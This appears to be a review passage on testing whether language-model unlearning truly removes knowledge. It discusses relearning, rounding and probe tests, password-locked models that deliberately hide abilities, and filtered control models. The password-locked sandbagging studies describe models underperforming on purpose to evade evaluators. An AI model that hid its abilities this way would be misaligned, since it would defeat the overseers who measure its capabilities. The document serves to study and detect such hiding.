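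Retraining on the full forget set probably taught the model something new. In several of Xu and colleagues' runs, the retrained model did better than the original, with accuracy of up to 83.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning and then relearning can improve a model's internal representations. A simpler explanation is that the model had extra training on the tested material.

Even when compared with a reference model, relearning speed is weaker evidence for some capabilities than for others. Other knowledge is little help in learning a stranger's birthday, so a model that relearns one much faster than the reference probably still had it. But a model good at programming will quickly learn to find software flaws whether or not it has done so before. The reference therefore has to match the unlearned model in general ability and in everything else except the forgotten material. If unlearning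 has damaged the model's general ability, it may relearn slowly even if the knowledge is still there.

Testers could avoid these difficulties by using only tests that can't teach the model anything, but those tests are less sensitive. When Xu and colleagues rounded the weights of the damaged Yi-6B to 4 bits, its accuracy on the forgotten material stayed at zero, and with a jailbreak it reached only 0.03%. Retraining on the forget set raised it to 78.2%.

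## How the tests perform on models whose contents are known

Rounding recovered nothing from the damaged Yi-6B model, while retraining recovered almost everything, so at least one of the two tests was misleading. Nobody could tell which, because nobody knew what the model still contained. Testers can measure a test's error rate only on models whose contents they already know.

They need two kinds of model, which laboratories call controls. A positive control has the ability but hides it. The share of positive controls in which a test finds the ability is the test's sensitivity $s$. A negative control never learned the ability, so anything the test finds there is a false alarm. If $f$ is the share of negative controls that produce a false alarm, a null result multiplies the odds that a capability is gone by

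$$\frac{1-f}{1-s}.$$

With a sensitivity of 0.9, this factor is 10 if the test gives no false alarms and 5 if it gives false alarms for half of the models that lack the capability.

### Abilities locked behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned capable models to do their best only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. These models served as positive controls, because the researchers could use the password to confirm that the ability was there and then check how much of it each method recovered without the password. Their wider concern was that evaluators might not notice a model performing below its ability, for whatever reason.

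The locked models had about seven billion weights. Their main tasks were writing programs, solving math problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

Fine-tuning on good answers worked best. On the three tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. One example can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability. MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a letter carries much less information than a full solution. A tester who stopped at ten examples could have missed most of the model's hidden ability on MMLU.

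Prompting fell short on MMLU, where Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the model to answer badly even when the prompt included a worked example with the right answer. They concluded that prompting with examples is sometimes not enough to recover a hidden ability, but that fine-tuning usually is. They had not tried to make the models resist jailbreaks, so these models are a poor guide to what cleverer prompts can miss.

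The examples didn't have to cover the whole hidden ability. Fine-tuning on one subject usually restored the others about as well as fine-tuning on a mixture, although the results for MMLU varied by subject. This mostly held even when each subject had its own password. These results support the design of Deeb and Roger's test, in which they retrained a model on some facts and tested it on others. On two of the four tasks, even fine-tuning on the weak model's answers raised the score slightly. The locked model already gave answers of that quality, so the training probably weakened the lock.

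Fine-tuning on poor examples recovered less of the hidden capability. Models fine-tuned on answers from Llama 7B, an older model, outperformed Llama 7B but often performed much worse than they did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used examples written by an earlier Claude.

An evaluator without good examples can still use reinforcement learning if they can recognise a right answer. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 answers and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64, repeating the process 50 times. This recovered most of the ability to write and criticise code, but only if the locked model was already right often enough. The results were worse in mathematics, where the model was so rarely right that there was little to reward. The method also failed on models locked into producing random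 tokens. Many unlearned models produce gibberish about the forgotten subject, so if reinforcement learning failed on one of them, that would be weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

### What an ignorant model scores on WMDP

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) supplied the negative control that earlier work on WMDP had lacked. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without text on the biology that the benchmark covers.

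They filtered the text in two steps. First, they had a language model compile 6,178 technical terms from papers on the unwanted subjects, and kept every document that contained fewer than two of them. This cleared more than 90% of the documents with very little computation. A small classifier then judged the rest. Applying both steps to all the training data added 0.83% to the computation needed for training. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8% to 9% of the total. The "weak" filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens but used the classifier on the last 50 billion, which included much more scientific text.

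In the results table, "guessable" questions are the 405 that three other language models all answered correctly when shown only the options. For the fifth column, the researchers gave the model one answer at a time, so that it couldn't compare the options, and counted the most probable answer as its choice.

| Model | All biology questions | Guessable | Not guessable | Answers scored separately | General tests |
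|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

A model trained on almost no text about these subjects scores about 40% on the full test. Random guessing would score 25% on average, and always choosing the longest option would score 46%.

RMU models that scored about 30% probably did worse than they would have if they had never seen the material, which suggests that their low scores came more from interference with answering than from missing knowledge. Łucki and colleagues raised an NPO model's score from 29.5% to 40.4% by deleting some of its weights. If a Zephyr model that had never seen the material would also score 40%, the deletion may have restored only the NPO model's ability to take the test. But their RMU model reached 61.6% after retraining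 on ten harmless questions, which is too high to explain this way.

Scoring the answers separately brings the scores of models that lack the knowledge close to 25%, so this version of the test gives few false alarms. But those scores are only about ten points below the scores of models that have the knowledge, so a partial loss would be hard to measure.

The filtered models might have scored low because they had seen fewer exam questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 harmless exam documents. Both scores rose by about two points on the questions that could not be guessed. Because practice with the exam format did so little for a model that lacked the knowledge, it is unlikely to explain the RMU model's 32-point gain from ten questions in the relearning test.

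### Retraining models that have nothing to recover

O'Brien and colleagues also retrained their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The filtered models' scores stayed the same for more than 10,000 steps. The researchers had also suppressed the biology knowledge in an unfiltered model with representation rerouting, which they call circuit breaking, and that model soon regained it. The test therefore distinguished hidden knowledge from absent knowledge, using text that could hardly have taught either model the answers.

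Next, O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on biology papers from WMDP's own forget set, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. With this data, a model that lacked the knowledge could improve by learning it rather than recovering it. The filtered models were the hardest to retrain, with resistance estimated at more than ten times that of the best methods applied after training. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 300 million tokens is not very much, since anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more. Finding good text may be harder, because WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

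One test did give a false alarm. O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to the activations that made a model answer 32 sample questions correctly, then applied the same changes while it answered others. The filtered models' multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, but their scores did not rise when each answer was scored separately. They suspect that the changes gave the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Feng and colleagues raised a similar objection to optimised prompts. In this case, the filtered models had almost no hidden knowledge that could explain the gain.

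O'Brien and colleagues also tested Shumailov and colleagues' point that a user can supply missing knowledge in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions, each hard for non-experts but easy for anyone who had read a particular paper's abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding representation rerouting to a filtered model prevented this, but fine-tuning then undid the rerouting. Filtering therefore offers little protection against someone who connects the model to a search engine that can find the missing information.

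### Filtering single tokens

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents, because a document on another subject may contain a few sentences of medicine, and much of a medical document may be about something else. A classifier labelled each token as medical or not, and the training software replaced the medical ones with a blank marker.

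The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one thirtieth of the computation. Both kinds of model scored near chance on two medical exams.

Rathi and Radford then retrained the models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. Compared with a model unlearned with RMU, the model trained with filtered tokens needed 13 times as much text (their summary says about ten times), and the model trained with filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as much, perhaps because it had learned some medicine from the documents that remained. Incomplete filtering can therefore make a model that was meant to lack knowledge hard to distinguish from one that is suppressing it.

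Before retraining, the RMU model had seemed to have less medical knowledge than the model with filtered tokens. Its loss on medical text was 10.7, three times that of the filtered model and close to the 11.5 expected from random guessing among about 100,000 tokens. But a model never trained on medical text can still predict the ordinary English in a medical paper, so extremely poor performance can be a sign of interference, as with the WMDP scores.

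Gibberish is a less reliable sign. When Rathi and Radford asked filtered models how adults get botulism, one answered fluently that the causes were bullying, peer pressure and social media, as a model ignorant of the subject might. Another rambled about cell division until it reached the length limit. These models were small, but they show that a model can produce gibberish about a subject because it never learned it.

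Probes can give false alarms too. Rathi and Radford trained linear probes to tell medical tokens from others, and the probes did almost as well on the filtered models as on an unfiltered one. A model can register that a word is unfamiliar without having any medical knowledge, so a probe's success at detecting a text's subject is not evidence that the model has knowledge of that subject. Probes did much worse on the token-filtered models than on the unfiltered one at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so probing for finer distinctions is a better test.

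### Sixty models with and without the same facts

To estimate error rates, testers need many control models that have the knowledge and many that lack it. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, trained 30 small Llama models on facts about 20 of TOFU's fictitious authors, in formats such as biographies and reworded questions. They trained another 30 on similar text without those facts. For each test, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge would score higher than a randomly chosen model without it. A test that does no better than chance would get 0.5.

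Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, used the same design and added several tests that look inside the model:

| Test | Dorna and colleagues | Lee, Kim and Jo |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Word overlap with the true answer | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Word overlap after a jailbreak | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.89 |
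| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Similarity of activations to the reference's | – | 0.65 |
| Predictions read from the middle layers | – | 0.93 |
| Transplanted activations | – | 0.97 |

Sampling error could explain the differences between the two columns. With 30 models in each group, the margin of error on a value of 0.79 is about ±0.12.

The last test is new. Lee, Kim and Jo run the same question through the unlearned model and the original, and copy the unlearned model's activations at one layer into the original. If those activations no longer carry the answer, the original's log-probability for the answer drops. Let $\Delta_l$ be the drop at layer $l$, and $\Delta_l^{\text{ref}}$ the drop when the activations come from the never-trained reference. The score is

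$$\frac{\sum_l \min\!\big(\max(\Delta_l,0),\,\Delta_l^{\text{ref}}\big)}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ref}}},$$

summed over the layers where the reference causes a noticeable drop. A score of 1 means the unlearned model's activations are as uninformative as the reference's, and 0 means the answer is intact.

The test was also tried on models that had learned only part of the material. The score was 0.15 for a small model trained without a tenth of the facts and 0.50 for one trained without half. A test whose score rises in proportion to what is missing can help detect partial removal, which a pass-or-fail test would miss.

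To use these figures in Bayes' rule, we need a sensitivity and a false-alarm rate at a particular cut-off, and we can't calculate either from the separation alone. Suppose, for illustration, that the scores in the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. A test with a separation of 0.97 can then classify about 91% of each group correctly, so a null result raises the probability of absence from 50% to 91%. At 0.79, the separation for word overlap, the probability rises only to 72%.

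These figures apply to models that had learned the facts and had not been trained to hide them. A test that works on such models can still miss suppressed knowledge. Reading predictions from the middle layers achieved a separation of 0.93. But when Lee, Kim and Jo used this test on a model trained to say it didn't know, one fact got a score of 80% erased. Transplanting the activations into the original model gave a score of 21% for the same fact, because the original model's later layers could still extract the answer from them.

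*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extends this way of checking tests to models that handle images as well as text.

### How much four successes are worth

The sensitivity measured on password-locked models is more relevant, but it comes from far fewer cases. Fine-tuning on good answers found the hidden ability in all four main tasks, although it recovered only part of the ability to explain mistakes in code. The measured sensitivity is therefore 100%, which would make a null result conclusive if taken literally.

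Four successes in four cases don't show that a test has high sensitivity. A test that detects a capability in only 47% of the models that have it would succeed four times out of four about 5% of the time, since $0.47^4\approx0.05$. At that sensitivity, and with no false alarms, failing to find the capability raises the probability that it is absent from 50% to only 65%. To show with 95% confidence that the sensitivity is at least 90%, testers would need 29 successes in 29 independent cases.

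Other studies offer some support. O'Brien and colleagues cite several, including *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and others, 2025), that found fine-tuning on a few examples especially efficient at bringing out hidden abilities. Their own experiment with Wikipedia text also succeeded, as did Deeb and Roger's with planted birthdays. There are still few cases, though, and they are similar to each other.

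### How far the results carry over

The tests may also be less sensitive on unlearned models than these measurements suggest. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a real model's reasons for hiding an ability may be more complicated than the one simple rule a password lock can follow. They add that most of their locked models had learned to respond to the password by imitating a model specially trained for the task, which may have made the ability easier to bring out.

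They tested part of this concern on a toy task, in which models with 18 million weights applied a series of simple functions to short lists of numbers. Models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards by fine-tuning. They still needed few examples, but a tester who had chosen how many to use based on the easier models could have missed the ability in the harder ones. Positive controls made with the same unlearning method as the model under test would be more informative, but it is difficult to make sure that the method has hidden the knowledge without destroying it.

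Negative controls have the opposite problem, because they may have learned some of the material that filtering was meant to remove. O'Brien and colleagues' list of terms caught 98% of the unwanted documents in a labelled sample, but most of that sample was scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, so the list may miss more of the relevant text in other forms. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and deliberately adding even a few more errors made filtering much less effective. If a test correctly detects material that a filtered model has learned, the tester will count the result as a false alarm.

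The filtered models are also small, and O'Brien and colleagues did not train theirs to act as chatbots. A larger model might learn more from the text a filter misses, or infer more from the permitted text. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that this trend could reverse in much larger ones.

Training such controls is expensive. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs under a computing contract worth $476,000. They have published the models, so other researchers can check their own tests for false alarms without paying for the training again.
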